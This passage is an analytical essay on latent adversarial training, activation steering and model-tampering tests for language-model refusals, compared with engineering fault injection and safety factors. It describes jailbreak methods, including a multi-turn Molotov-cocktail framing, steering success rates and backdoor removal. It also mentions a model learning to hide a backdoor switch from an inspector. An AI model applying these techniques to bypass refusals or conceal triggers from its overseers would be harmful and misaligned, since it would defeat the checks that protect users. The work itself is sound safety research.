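A reader of Jermyn's post asked why the training wouldn't just teach the Agent to hide the switch better, and Jermyn agreed that it could. A developer would have trouble noticing, because the Surgeon finds nothing whether the switch is gone or hidden. This is worse than the usual doubt about a passed fault-injection test, because the training optimizes the Agent to pass.

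### Finding the worst perturbation and training against it

Casper and colleagues express latent adversarial training as a contest over a single quantity. They split the model at a chosen layer. The first part, $f$, turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns the activations into an output. Let $y$ be the desired output, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\epsilon$ the largest change the adversary may make. The aim is then

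$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For each prompt, the adversary picks the perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes the loss as large as possible, and the developer picks the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible. Nobody can solve this exactly for a language model, so researchers alternate between the two sides:

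1. Choose the layers to attack and the limit $\epsilon$. Casper and colleagues usually attacked one early layer of a language model, while Sheshadri and colleagues got better results with four, spread evenly through the model.
2. Run some prompts through the model and record the activations at those layers.
3. Calculate how the loss would change if each activation changed slightly, and move the activations a small step in the direction that increases it. If the total change exceeds $\epsilon$, scale it back. Repeat this several times.
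4. Keep the resulting perturbation fixed and update the weights to reduce the loss.
5. Start again with new prompts, because the updated model will have different weaknesses.

A toy model with only two activations computes a score, 4 times the first activation minus 3 times the second, and refuses a request when the score is positive. A harmful request produces the activations 2 and 1, which give a score of 5, so the model refuses.

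If $\epsilon$ is 1.5, the most damaging perturbation changes the activations to 0.8 and 1.9. The score falls to −2.5 and the model complies. Suppose training then changes the second weight from −3 to 3. The score without an attack is now 11. The most damaging perturbation of the same size lowers it only to 3.5, so the model still refuses. A perturbation of size 2.5 would succeed.

In this version, the adversary only has to make the desired output less likely. Researchers call it *untargeted*. If the desired output is a refusal, an adversary that makes the model produce gibberish has done its job, although gibberish harms nobody. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore use a *targeted* adversary, which looks for the perturbation that makes a specific harmful output $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

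$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

If the prompt asks for bomb-making instructions, $\tilde{y}$ would be the instructions and $y$ a refusal. The adversary changes only the activations for the prompt's tokens, because its target answer differs from the model's. In the experiments, untargeted training worked about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and much worse against others.

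The targeted version still doesn't require the developer to know what triggers the harmful behaviour but, unlike the original, it requires her to know roughly what the behaviour looks like. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a general collection of harmful text was enough for a model with a hidden trigger.

### Why the adversary needs a budget

An adversary that can make any change to the activations will always win. In Jermyn's example, a developer wants a model never to output the word "kill". If the Surgeon can change the last layer, it can push the activations so far towards "kill" that the model outputs the word regardless of what the earlier layers computed. Training against this attack doesn't teach the model when violence is wrong. At best, it would make the model unable to use the word, even in a history lesson.

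Jermyn therefore suggests barring the Surgeon from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in any other layer, and limiting the size of each change. Without these limits, the Surgeon could replace the whole internal state, and the model would in effect be answering a different prompt. He expects developers to notice when the limits are too loose, because the Surgeon will win every time. Limits that are too tight are harder to notice, because the lack of failures looks like success.

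The form of the limit can matter as much as its size. Another reader of Jermyn's post pointed out that the RSA-2048 switch might be a single activation that has to become very large. If each activation can change only a little, the Surgeon can't flip the switch directly. It would have to find small changes to many earlier activations that together flip it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader proposed limiting the total change instead and letting the Surgeon divide it among the activations in any way.

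Suppose the switch needs a change of 100 in a layer with 4,096 activations. Three possible limits would allow the following changes:

| Limit | Largest change to one activation alone | Largest equal change to all 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Each change at most 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of all changes at most 100 ($L_1$) | 100 | 0.02 |
| Square root of the sum of squares at most 100 ($L_2$) | 100 | 1.56 |

The first limit allows a much larger total change to the layer, but only the other two let the Surgeon flip the switch.

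Researchers who train language models this way have mostly used the $L_2$ limit. Casper and colleagues also keep every altered activation within the range of values found in the unaltered batch, to reduce the risk of moving the model into an irrelevant state. They still accept that the method produces some states that no real input can. In their view, this freedom lets the method make up for failures that the developers haven't found.

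They also say that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several sizes in each experiment and kept one that worked well. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) limits the perturbation to 6.0 and takes 16 steps to find it, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a limit of 2.0 and 8 steps for three different models. A limit of 6.0 isn't necessarily three times as severe as a limit of 2.0, because activations can be much larger in one model or layer than in another. For the same reason, the limit of 2.0 may test one of the three models more harshly than another.

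These researchers have most of what engineers call a fault model, but their only reason for the size of the perturbation is that the training worked.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) limits its adversary in a way that is easier to interpret. The adversary changes the weights of early layers instead of individual activations, and the main restriction is that the model must still behave reasonably well on harmless prompts. A developer can check this by reading the model's answers, but she still has to decide how much deterioration to allow.

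### What the training achieved

The results from 2024 were encouraging, but they came from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In one test on Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote the beginning of a compliant answer for the model and let it continue. This jailbreak succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after training that also attacked the activations and the vectors for the input tokens. Adding these attacks lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%. On an older model, the method did about as well as, or better than, a rival that searches for actual jailbreak prompts, and it needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model. It also greatly weakened five planted backdoors without using their triggers. Casper and colleagues had more mixed results, and in some configurations the training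 made a planted behaviour more entrenched. Sheshadri and colleagues could also still get past their own trained Llama-3 model with ordinary prompts, by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails for school and then how to make one.

They had hoped the training would remove the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour instead of merely suppressing them, but they say their results don't confirm this. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) addressed part of that question by examining how the training changes the way a model represents refusal.

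Much of the work from 2026 aims to make the method more efficient or broader. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation by using a slimmed-down copy of the model for the attack. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) replaces the hundreds or thousands of harmful examples used in earlier work with 66 statements about personality, none of which mentions a harm. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses the same approach, with an adversary that pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements. Any protection this kind of training gives against jailbreaks can't come from training the model to refuse those particular requests.

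*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier methods for adversaries that produce too narrow a range of behaviour, and it drops the fixed harmful target. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains on simulated versions of the activations that jailbreaks cause, including kinds missing from its examples. This method is not guaranteed to cover every failure, and prompts written in a cipher may produce activations that its simulation can hardly reach. An adversary that perturbs activations can therefore miss states that real prompts produce, and can also create states that no prompt could.

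### A building that holds five times its load

The comparison with safety engineering comes from *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk by Stephen Casper (2024), who worked on both of the 2024 papers. Casper wants to shrink the gap between the failures that developers find and the ones they don't, and to estimate its size. To estimate it, developers would use attacks on activations and weights to test a model as well as to train it, which brings the method closer to fault injection.

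Casper presents this as the old safety engineering principle of testing a system under stresses at least as strong as those it will meet in use, and ideally stronger. For example, he says engineers often design a building with a safety factor of "five or something", so that it can hold five times its maximum expected load. He gives no source for the figure and doesn't mention fault injection.

The example of overloading a floor supports severe tests in general more than it supports changing activations. Overloading applies more of the same kind of load the floor will carry in use, so the closest equivalent for a language model would be a harder set of prompts. Changing activations is more like removing a column to see whether the floor stays up, and fault injection would have been a better precedent for that.

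Neither of the 2024 papers uses the safety-engineering argument. Casper and colleagues credit the posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn, and both papers build on earlier machine-learning research in which adversaries made small changes to images or activations. Jermyn's remark about a fuzzer is the closest he or either paper comes to mentioning fault injection. The similarity to Voas's argument therefore looks like a coincidence. These researchers don't discuss the objections engineers had already raised to Voas's method, such as the difficulty of knowing whether a real bug would cause the injected error.

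Casper said that he and Zora Che were about to test the assumption behind his comparison, that a model's resistance to attacks on its activations and weights predicts its resistance to prompts that are hard to foresee. A 2025 study of model tampering later examined this question.

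## The objection that only states which can really occur should count

People can overload a floor, so Casper's example describes something that might happen. But a researcher who alters activations may put a model into a state that no prompt could produce. The objection is that a failure in such a state harms nobody and shouldn't count against the model.

Suppose a system spends a share $P(s)$ of its time in state $s$, and does harm there with probability $H(s)$. Its overall rate of harm is

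$$\sum_s P(s)\,H(s)$$

A state that never occurs has $P(s) = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum, even if the system always does harm in it. A tester can measure $H(s)$ by corrupting states directly, but she learns nothing about $P(s)$ because she picks the states herself.

The objection is stronger for language models than for cars. A particle can flip any bit in the speed limiter's memory, so hardly any value of the limit is impossible, and engineers can only argue about how rare each value is. When the chips work properly, a language model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it has processed. If no sequence of tokens produces a certain state, the model will never enter it unless somebody uses a hook to change the activations.

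Guarding against impossible states can also make a model less capable. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 model lost some general knowledge when they added attacks on its internals to its training. That loss may be acceptable if the training protects against real prompts, but it would be a waste if the training only prevented failures that can't happen.

Engineers have measured how much injected errors differ from real ones, and the differences are large.

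### What a real bug does to memory

The simplest way to imitate a bug is to flip a bit in the program's data. In 2000, Madeira and colleagues found that a tool of this kind couldn't imitate about 44% of a set of real bugs. *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014) says the method is unsuitable for mistakes that involve several statements and complex data structures. If a programmer forgets a loop, for example, a whole list may stay empty, and no single flipped bit has that effect.

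Invalid arguments of the kind that Ballista used have a similar problem. In *Injection Of Faults At Component Interfaces And Inside The Component Code*, Moraes, Barbosa and colleagues (2006) examined whether such arguments resemble the consequences of real bugs. They corrupted the values passed between components of Java and C applications, and separately planted typical programming errors inside the components. The two kinds of fault affected the system differently.

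Lanzaro and colleagues then examined how bugs in a component affect the data it shares with the rest of a program. They used three popular libraries: Libxml2, which reads and writes XML files, Libbzip2, which compresses data, and SQLite, a database. They planted 2,957 bugs in the source code, one at a time, drawn from 12 kinds of mistake that often survive into released software, such as a missing function call. For each bug, they recorded every value the library wrote to memory accessible to the main program, and compared those values with the ones from a golden run.

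| | Libxml2 | Libbzip2 | SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs planted | 1,471 | 463 | 1,023 |
| No visible effect | 68.0% | 72.4% | 47.9% |
| Shared data corrupted, output correct | 10.0% | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Output wrong | 15.8% | 8.4% | 17.8% |
| Crash or hang | 6.1% | 1.3% | 13.5% |

When a bug corrupted the shared data, the median amount corrupted was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library. Fewer than 40% of these bugs confined the corruption to 8 bytes, the most that the processor handles in one operation.

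Some injection tools only make a library function return a wrong value, such as an error code. But in the experiment, about three quarters of the wrong return values came with corrupted memory. Most of SQLite's failures involved no wrong return value, so a program that checked only return values would have missed them.

These results also show that an unrealistic test can be too easy to pass. Suppose a car stores each setting in a table next to its inverted copy, and a bug copies the whole table one row out of place. The limiter then reads the wrong limit, but the inverted copy matches it, so the check misses the error. A tester who flipped one bit at a time would not find this flaw, because the check catches every such error. Evidence that injected errors are unrealistic is therefore a reason to doubt the tests a system passes as well as those it fails.

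The "actual" errors in the title of Lanzaro and colleagues' study come from planted bugs, because mature software such as SQLite has too few known bugs to study. The team relies on earlier evidence that planted bugs behave like real ones. That evidence includes a comparison of 12 real bugs with 24 planted ones in a single small program.

None of these researchers concludes that testers should stop injecting errors. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, a later study of the same question, recommends corrupting larger data structures, including corruption that the component doesn't report, and mixing flipped bits with boundary values and other changes to the data. Lanzaro and colleagues also found that the more often a library accessed a byte in a fault-free run, the more likely a bug was to corrupt it. The rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.95, depending on the library,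 so a tester can choose realistic targets without knowing of any bugs.

### One particle, several wrong bits

The quick way to simulate a particle strike is to flip a bit in a register. But a particle can also hit parts of the processor that programs can't access directly, such as logic gates and the many other flip-flops (cells that store one bit each). An error there may spread before it reaches a register.

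Mirkhani, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *Rethinking Error Injection for Effective Resilience*, flipped bits in the flip-flops of two processor designs and recorded the errors that reached the registers. On IVM, which executes instructions out of order to save time, 15% of these errors changed a single bit, while more than 60% changed between 2 and 10 bits at once. On LEON3, which executes instructions in order, about 45% changed a single bit. Some IVM errors also reached the registers in several stages, a few clock cycles apart.

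The choice of injection method can change the result considerably. *Quantitative Cross-Layer Evaluation of Transient-Fault Injection Techniques for Algorithm Comparison* (Schirmeier and Breddemann, 2019) cites experiments by Cho and colleagues that compared bit flips in flip-flops with bit flips in registers and program variables. The register and variable methods were quicker, but their results were wrong by a factor of up to 45, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

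Schirmeier and Breddemann found the same problem on the Arm Cortex-M0, a small processor with 20,956 gates but only 508 register bits in the version they tested. They ran 18 programs, injected 20,000 faults for each combination of program and method, and treated faults in the gates as the most realistic. One of the quicker methods flips a register bit when the program writes to that register. In protected versions of two sorting programs, this method produced 13.7 times as many silent wrong outputs as gate faults did for quicksort but only 0.54 times as many for bubblesort, so no single correction factor could fix both figures.

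Yet the quicker methods were good enough for choosing between programs. When Schirmeier and Breddemann compared programs by the expected number of failures, instead of the share of faults that cause a failure, almost every choice matched the one based on faults in the gates. The two measures differ because a slow program gives particles more time to strike. The protected bubblesort takes about 42 times as long as the unprotected one. Even if the protection made each fault ten times less likely to do harm, a run would suffer about four times as many harmful faults as a run of the unprotected program.

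This finding may not hold for larger processors. In other experiments, quick methods suggested that a protection had made a system up to 3.8 times less vulnerable, but for some programs the whole system had become up to 30% more vulnerable.

Schirmeier and Breddemann's study excludes fault injection used to test whether a protection catches every fault it should, because accuracy matters much less there. If the protection should let no wrong outputs through, it hardly matters whether the test finds that it let through 10% or 15%. The objection therefore mainly affects people who want to estimate a rate or rank systems, as Koopman's criticism of benchmarks did.

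Steering a language model resembles flipping a register bit. The researcher usually adds the same vector to every token at one layer, whereas changing the prompt alters many tokens' vectors at every layer, and these changes depend on one another. Even if each steered vector looked plausible on its own, the combination might never occur.

### Countable prompts, continuous activations

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that steering almost never produces a state that a prompt could produce. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. The function here takes a prompt and returns the activations, and the paper argues that it almost never reaches the steered ones.

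Prompts are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with the shortest. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation vector for its last token, so the vectors that prompts can produce are countable too. But the space of all possible vectors is continuous, and a vector chosen at random from it has zero probability of being one that a prompt can produce. Similarly, fractions are countable, and a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction.

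However, researchers choose steering vectors deliberately. They usually run the model on two sets of prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. Since both averages come from the model's own activations, adding the resulting vector might conceivably move the model from one prompt's state exactly to another's.

To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues build on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. If we steer a common type of language model on one prompt, the squared distance between the steered vector and the natural vector of another prompt is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is zero either for all weights or for almost none. For example, the polynomial $x^2 - 3x + 2$ is zero only when $x$ is 1 or 2, so a randomly chosen $x$ will almost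 surely be neither.

The proof therefore requires only one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero. The paper constructs such weights for steering vectors calculated from averages, and proves a similar result for random vectors. The weights of real models aren't random, but they start out that way, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a finite number of training steps preserves the property.

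A researcher could still choose a vector to turn one prompt's state into another's. Mishra and colleagues prove that the steered state and the other prompt's state will almost surely differ again at the next token. A prompt would have to match the steered run at every token to reproduce it.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. If it stores each activation in 16 bits, there are 65,536 possible values, so a vector of 2,048 activations has at most about $10^{9864}$ states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the possible prompts outnumber these states once they are about 2,100 tokens long. Some long prompts must then share a vector, and counting alone can't rule out that one of them matches a steered vector exactly. Matching the vectors of all the tokens would be far harder. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover rounding,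 but a heavily rounded version of one model gave similar results in their experiments.

### Looking for the missing prompt

The experiments used three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. Mishra and colleagues steered them away from refusing harmful requests or towards an "evil" personality, with ten test prompts for each. They then looked for a prompt that would produce the same activations without steering.

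They first tried SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

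The algorithm was then made to settle for the nearest token at each position. In most cases this returned the original prompt exactly, and in the others it came close. Given the reconstructed prompt, the model always answered as it would without steering. The nearest prompt the search could find therefore led to quite different behaviour from steering. This supports the objection better than the proof does, because it concerns what the model does.

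SipIt only searches for prompts of the same length as the original. Another test used longer prompts, with between 1 and 64 example exchanges before the request. Enough of these examples can weaken a model's refusals, and if they did so in the same way as steering, the activations should have moved towards the steered ones. In the Llama model, the activations moved further away as the number of examples grew, although the model refused less often with 32 or 64 examples. In the other two models, the distance changed less, but the activations never came close to matching the steered ones.

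Mishra and colleagues accept that a failed search of this kind doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. They used only a few methods on ten requests of each type, and there are far too many prompts to try them all.

### A model that resisted the text but not the steering

In their last experiment, Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text-only attack. They used 572 harmful requests and seven models, including a Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained by attacking its activations. The table compares that model with the ordinary Llama-3.

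| Share of requests not refused | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same model after latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The two models look about equally weak under steering but very different under the text attack. A company that offered the trained model only through a text interface would have been badly misled if it had used the steering result to predict this attack.

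On the other six models, the text attack succeeded between 77% and 99.7% of the time, and steering succeeded at least 98% of the time. Anyone who predicted from the steering results that the text attack would work would have been right about six of the seven models. But steering worked on all seven, so its results could not be used to identify the model that would resist the text attack.

The measurements are rough. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of a list of common refusal phrases, so gibberish would also count as a success. By this measure, the Qwen model complied with 56% of the requests even without an attack.

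A score of 0.0% on one text attack also does not mean that the model is safe from other text attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues had already bypassed their own training method with ordinary prompts. Those prompts may have exploited the same weakness that steering exposes, or a different one, and neither experiment shows which.

The trained model also suggests that unreachable states matter, because training on them seems to have helped it resist attacks that use real prompts. During training, the adversary put the model into states that almost surely no prompt produces exactly, and the finished model resisted a prompt attack that nearly always worked on the original. Some of the improvement came from ordinary refusal training, but in the earlier tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, adding the internal attacks to that training halved the success rate of another jailbreak.

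### What follows if a state is impossible

Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering doesn't by itself imply a weakness to prompts, and they recommend reporting the two separately. The trained Llama-3 model is enough to establish the conclusion, even without the proof. They limit the conclusion to models that outsiders can reach only through text. An attacker can attach a hook to an open-weight model, so the steered state can occur and the objection doesn't apply to deliberate attacks.

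The proof that no prompt produces the exact steered state doesn't justify ignoring a failure under steering. The proof applies to a steering vector of any size, including one too small to change a single word of the answer. If being unreachable in this sense made a state irrelevant, a state that differed from a real one only in the twentieth decimal place would be irrelevant too.

Models already enter states of this kind in ordinary use. A company usually processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the rounding can differ slightly from one batch to another, so the same prompt may produce slightly different activations on a busy server than it does on its own. Mishra and colleagues had to accept near matches in their experiments to allow for this. If the model gave a harmful answer on the busy server, nobody would excuse it on the grounds that the exact activations were unusual.

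The useful question is whether some prompt produces a state close enough to the steered one to cause the same behaviour. The countability of prompts doesn't settle this. For example, a random real number is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

Distance alone may not settle it either. The toy model from the previous section computes 4 times its first activation minus 3 times its second, and refuses when the score is positive. Suppose that a different prompt for the same request produces the activations −1 and 3:

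| State | Activations | Score | Distance from the steered state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 and 1 | 5 | 1.5 | Refuses |
| Steered | 0.8 and 1.9 | −2.5 | 0 | Complies |
| Different prompt | −1 and 3 | −13 | 2.1 | Complies |

The different prompt behaves like the steered state, but a researcher who looked only at the nearest prompt would conclude that no prompt does. SipIt's nearest prompts in the real models could be misleading for the same reason. To find out, the researcher would need a measure of closeness that gives more weight to the changes that affect the answer, and would have to decide which changes those are.

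Different states can also produce exactly the same text, because the model only has to choose the same tokens. In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer into the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. It did so word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. They don't consider this a real jailbreak, since the user learns nothing new. But the result contradicts one reading of a caption in their paper, which describes steered behaviour as "not exhibited by any real prompt". Under the assumptions of the proof, that description is true of the activations but not of the text, and harmful instructions are just as usable whichever activations produced them.

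The objection also requires somebody to know which states are impossible. The A330's engineers were wrong about what spikes a faulty unit could send. In a language model, the set of reachable states is at least well defined, because anyone can run a prompt and record the result. But nobody can run every prompt, so apart from the proof about exact matches, saying that no prompt produces a state usually means that nobody has found one that does. Some tests also use impossible states deliberately, because a system that withstands conditions worse than the real ones should withstand the real ones too.

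When a system fails in a state that might not really occur, the best response is to investigate the cause. Piper and colleagues did this when they traced the bug in their timing monitor back to permitted settings. A researcher who makes a model misbehave by steering its activations could likewise work out what the steering changed and look for a prompt that changes the same thing.

In a preliminary attempt, Mishra and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that would reproduce a steered answer, but in the example they give, the model still refused. If such a search succeeds, the failure counts even under this objection. If it doesn't, the researcher can't tell whether no such prompt exists or it is just hard to find, and researchers altered activations in the first place because such prompts are hard to find.

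## Whether passing an internal test limits what inputs can do

Testing states that no prompt can produce is a problem only if the model fails in one of them. If the model behaves well in every state the test covers, and those include every state a prompt can produce, the impossible ones don't matter. That result would be stronger evidence than passing tests on any number of prompts, because it would also cover prompts nobody has thought of.

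To write the argument down, let $R$ be the set of states that inputs can produce at some layer, $T$ the set of states the tester has covered, and $S$ the set of states from which the model goes on to behave acceptably. Then

$$R \subseteq T \;\text{ and }\; T \subseteq S \;\Longrightarrow\; R \subseteq S$$

The logic is sound, and a tester can sometimes use it. The speed limiter keeps its limit in one byte, so $R$ contains at most 256 values, whatever the driver enters. A tester can try all 256 at every speed. If the limiter behaves acceptably each time, she knows that no entry can do harm through that byte.

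A language model's activations have far too many possible values for this. If the tester let $T$ be every possible vector, the adversary would always win, as in Jermyn's example. Researchers therefore search within a budget, a limited distance from the activations of prompts they already have. The argument works only if the activations of every other prompt fall within that distance of a known prompt's activations.

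Passing an internal test limits what inputs can do only if the tested perturbations cover every internal state that a prompt can produce. Nobody can check this condition by running every prompt, and strictly speaking it is usually false. At most layers, later computation reads the vectors of all the tokens, so the state of a 500-token prompt consists of 500 vectors, and no perturbation of a 10-token prompt can produce that state. The tester could compare only the vectors of the last tokens, but the model also uses the others.

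Some evidence suggests that the prompts that matter most produce activations far from those of ordinary prompts. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) reports that, in small language models, optimised jailbreaks generally shift activations further from those of harmless prompts than plain harmful requests do. A budget based on plain harmful requests could therefore be too small for jailbreaks. Context matters too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied the context while keeping the harmful request and the jailbreak the same, and found that a success rate measured in the default context gives an incomplete picture of success rates in other contexts.

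The tester also has to show that every state within the budget is safe. In practice, she looks for an unsafe state by following the loss uphill for a few steps, and finds none. This search checks only a tiny fraction of the states. Testing every combination of just two values for each of 4,096 activations would take about $10^{1233}$ runs.

### One activation and two budgets

Even with a perfect search, the result depends on a choice the tester can't justify. For example, a model might have a single activation and misbehave whenever it is above 2.5. The tester knows two prompts, which produce activations of 0 and 1, but there may be a third, unknown to her, that produces 3.

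| Budget | Range tested | Result | If the third prompt exists | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2 | Pass | Danger missed | Correct |
| 2 | −2 to 3 | Fail | Danger caught | False alarm |

The tester gets the same result whether or not the third prompt exists, so she can't use the test to determine which of the last two columns applies. She would have to know how far unknown prompts can move the activation, and knowing that would make the test almost unnecessary.

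A test with a budget of 1.6 also finds the danger. Its range ends at 2.6 and doesn't include 3, but everything above 2.5 is unsafe. If the model misbehaved only between 2.9 and 3.1, this test would miss it.

### Why overloading a floor works

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) carried out the test of internal attacks that Casper had announced in his talk. They repeat his comparison with buildings and add a source for the principle behind it, Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson's *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (2006), which compares how engineers and toxicologists use safety factors.

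Hansson (2006) explains in *Safe Design* that a safety factor is most commonly the largest load a structure can bear without a specified type of failure, divided by the load it actually bears. Suppose a floor will carry at most 10 tonnes and the engineer uses a factor of 2. She designs it for 20 tonnes. If it holds 20, she expects it to hold 7 or 13 without testing those loads.

She can do this because load has a scale, on which twenty tonnes is twice ten on any floor, and because she can estimate the heaviest load the floor will carry. She also assumes that more load is never better for the floor. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, call the corresponding assumption in toxicology monotonicity. It holds when a smaller dose is never more likely to cause a given harm than a larger one. If 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight had no observed ill effect on rats,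 a toxicologist might divide by 10, in case people are more sensitive, and treat anything below 0.4 as safe. Without monotonicity, the result at 4 would be no evidence about the effects of 0.4.

The assumption can fail even there. Clausen and Cantwell mention a debate about substances that cause more of a certain harm at a low dose than at a higher one. Buildings have exceptions too, since a heavy roof is less likely than a light one to blow off in a storm.

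The comparison with language models holds in one respect, because safety factors are partly meant for dangers nobody has foreseen. Hansson lists five sources of failure: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error. Engineers usually have no meaningful probabilities for the last three. Researchers who attack activations have the same reason to want a safety margin.

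But a safety factor usually protects against one particular way of failing. Hansson notes that a component may need one factor against bending permanently and another against fatigue. A floor that holds twice its load for an hour may still crack after a million footsteps. Similarly, if a model keeps refusing harmful requests when its activations change, a tester has learned little about whether it will reveal a hidden biological fact.

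### Distance without severity

A distance between activations is a number, so it looks like a load. The difference is that two changes of the same size can have completely different effects. A much larger change can even be harmless where a small one is not, as in the toy model from the earlier sections (4 times the first activation minus 3 times the second):

| State | Activations | Distance from the original | Score | Answer |
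|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 and 1 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| Small change | 0.8 and 1.9 | 1.5 | −2.5 | Complies |
| Huge change | 302 and 401 | 500 | 5 | Refuses |

A tester who tried only the huge change would conclude that the model could withstand anything up to 500, and she would have been right if there had been a floor.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) took pairs of images that each jailbroke a vision-language model, and gradually moved the model's activations from one image's state to the other's. The attack worked throughout in later layers, but in earlier layers it stopped working between the two states. So the unsafe states in the early layers were in separate regions, and a partial change did less harm than either no change or the full one. Researchers who attack language models often choose early layers.

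A larger attack can also destroy a model's ability to do harm. In *TamperBench*, a toolkit for attacking the internals of language models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that attacks with no limit on collateral damage produced models that an automatic score rated as very harmful but that might have lost the skills to give practical help. They therefore count only attacks that lower a model's score on a general test by at most 10%, whereas a floor test would not exclude a load for damaging the floor too much.

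The worst state within a budget of 2 is still at least as bad as the worst state within a budget of 1, because the larger budget includes everything the smaller one does. But this is true only of the worst state, and the tester has to search for it, whereas an engineer testing a floor can just put 20 tonnes on it. A larger budget leaves more states to search, so a real search can find a less harmful state with a budget of 2 than with a budget of 1.

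### How large the perturbation should be

Hansson distinguishes safety factors, which multiply, from safety margins, which add. The minimum distance between two aircraft is a margin. A perturbation budget is also a margin, because it adds a fixed distance around the states of known prompts. To turn it into a factor, a researcher would need an expected distance to multiply, like the 10 tonnes in the floor example.

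The obvious way to set the budget is to measure how far known jailbreaks move the activations. The researcher could collect several families of jailbreaks, set the budget to cover all but one, and check whether it also covers the one left out. This would at least give her a reason for the number, which researchers who use latent adversarial training mostly lack. She could also express distances relative to how much the activations vary between ordinary prompts, so that a budget of 2 would mean roughly the same thing in two different models.

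She would still have trouble with the extremes. Structural engineers often take a characteristic load, such as one that only 5% of loads exceed, and multiply it by a factor. Even with good data, they often can't tell which of several probability distributions fits, and Hansson points out that the distributions may agree in the middle but differ greatly in the tails. Clausen and colleagues see the tails as a shared problem of engineering and toxicology. The problem is worse for prompts than for natural loads such as snow, because attackers look for unusual prompts on purpose.

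The bigger difficulty is that a budget large enough to include the jailbreaks will usually be too large for any model to pass. If the toy model's other prompt produces the activations 302 and 401, the tester needs a budget of 500 to include it, but a perturbation slightly larger than 1 is enough to make the model comply. The jailbreak is far away because changing the prompt changes many things that don't affect the answer, while the adversary puts the whole budget into the one direction that does. Measured as a safety factor, the model's strength would be about 1/500, even though it refuses both prompts.

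More known prompts would allow a smaller budget, but the budget shrinks slowly as prompts are added if the states vary in many directions. If they vary independently in only 100 directions, halving the distance to the nearest known prompt takes roughly $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, times as many prompts.

A single budget is therefore a poor basis for a claim about all inputs. Increasing the budget until the model fails, and reporting where that happened, is more informative. If an update lowers the failing budget from 6 to 2, the developer has reason to investigate, even though neither number is a limit on what prompts can do. The developer should also check how useful the model is at each budget, as Hossain and colleagues do, because training with a larger budget has drawbacks. Clausen and colleagues call this kind of drawback a countervailing risk. Just as a thicker floor weighs more, a model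 trained to withstand very large perturbations may refuse harmless requests.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Nobody can prove that the tested states include every state that inputs can reach, so Che and colleagues looked for empirical evidence instead. They compared many models to see whether those vulnerable to internal attacks were also vulnerable to prompt attacks, and which kind of attack did more damage.

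The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used eight "unlearning" methods and saved eight versions of the model during training with each, which made 65 models when they added one that another team had published. They measured hazardous knowledge by the share of multiple-choice questions a model answered correctly, which was 70% for the original model. They judged an attack by how far it brought an unlearned model's score back up.

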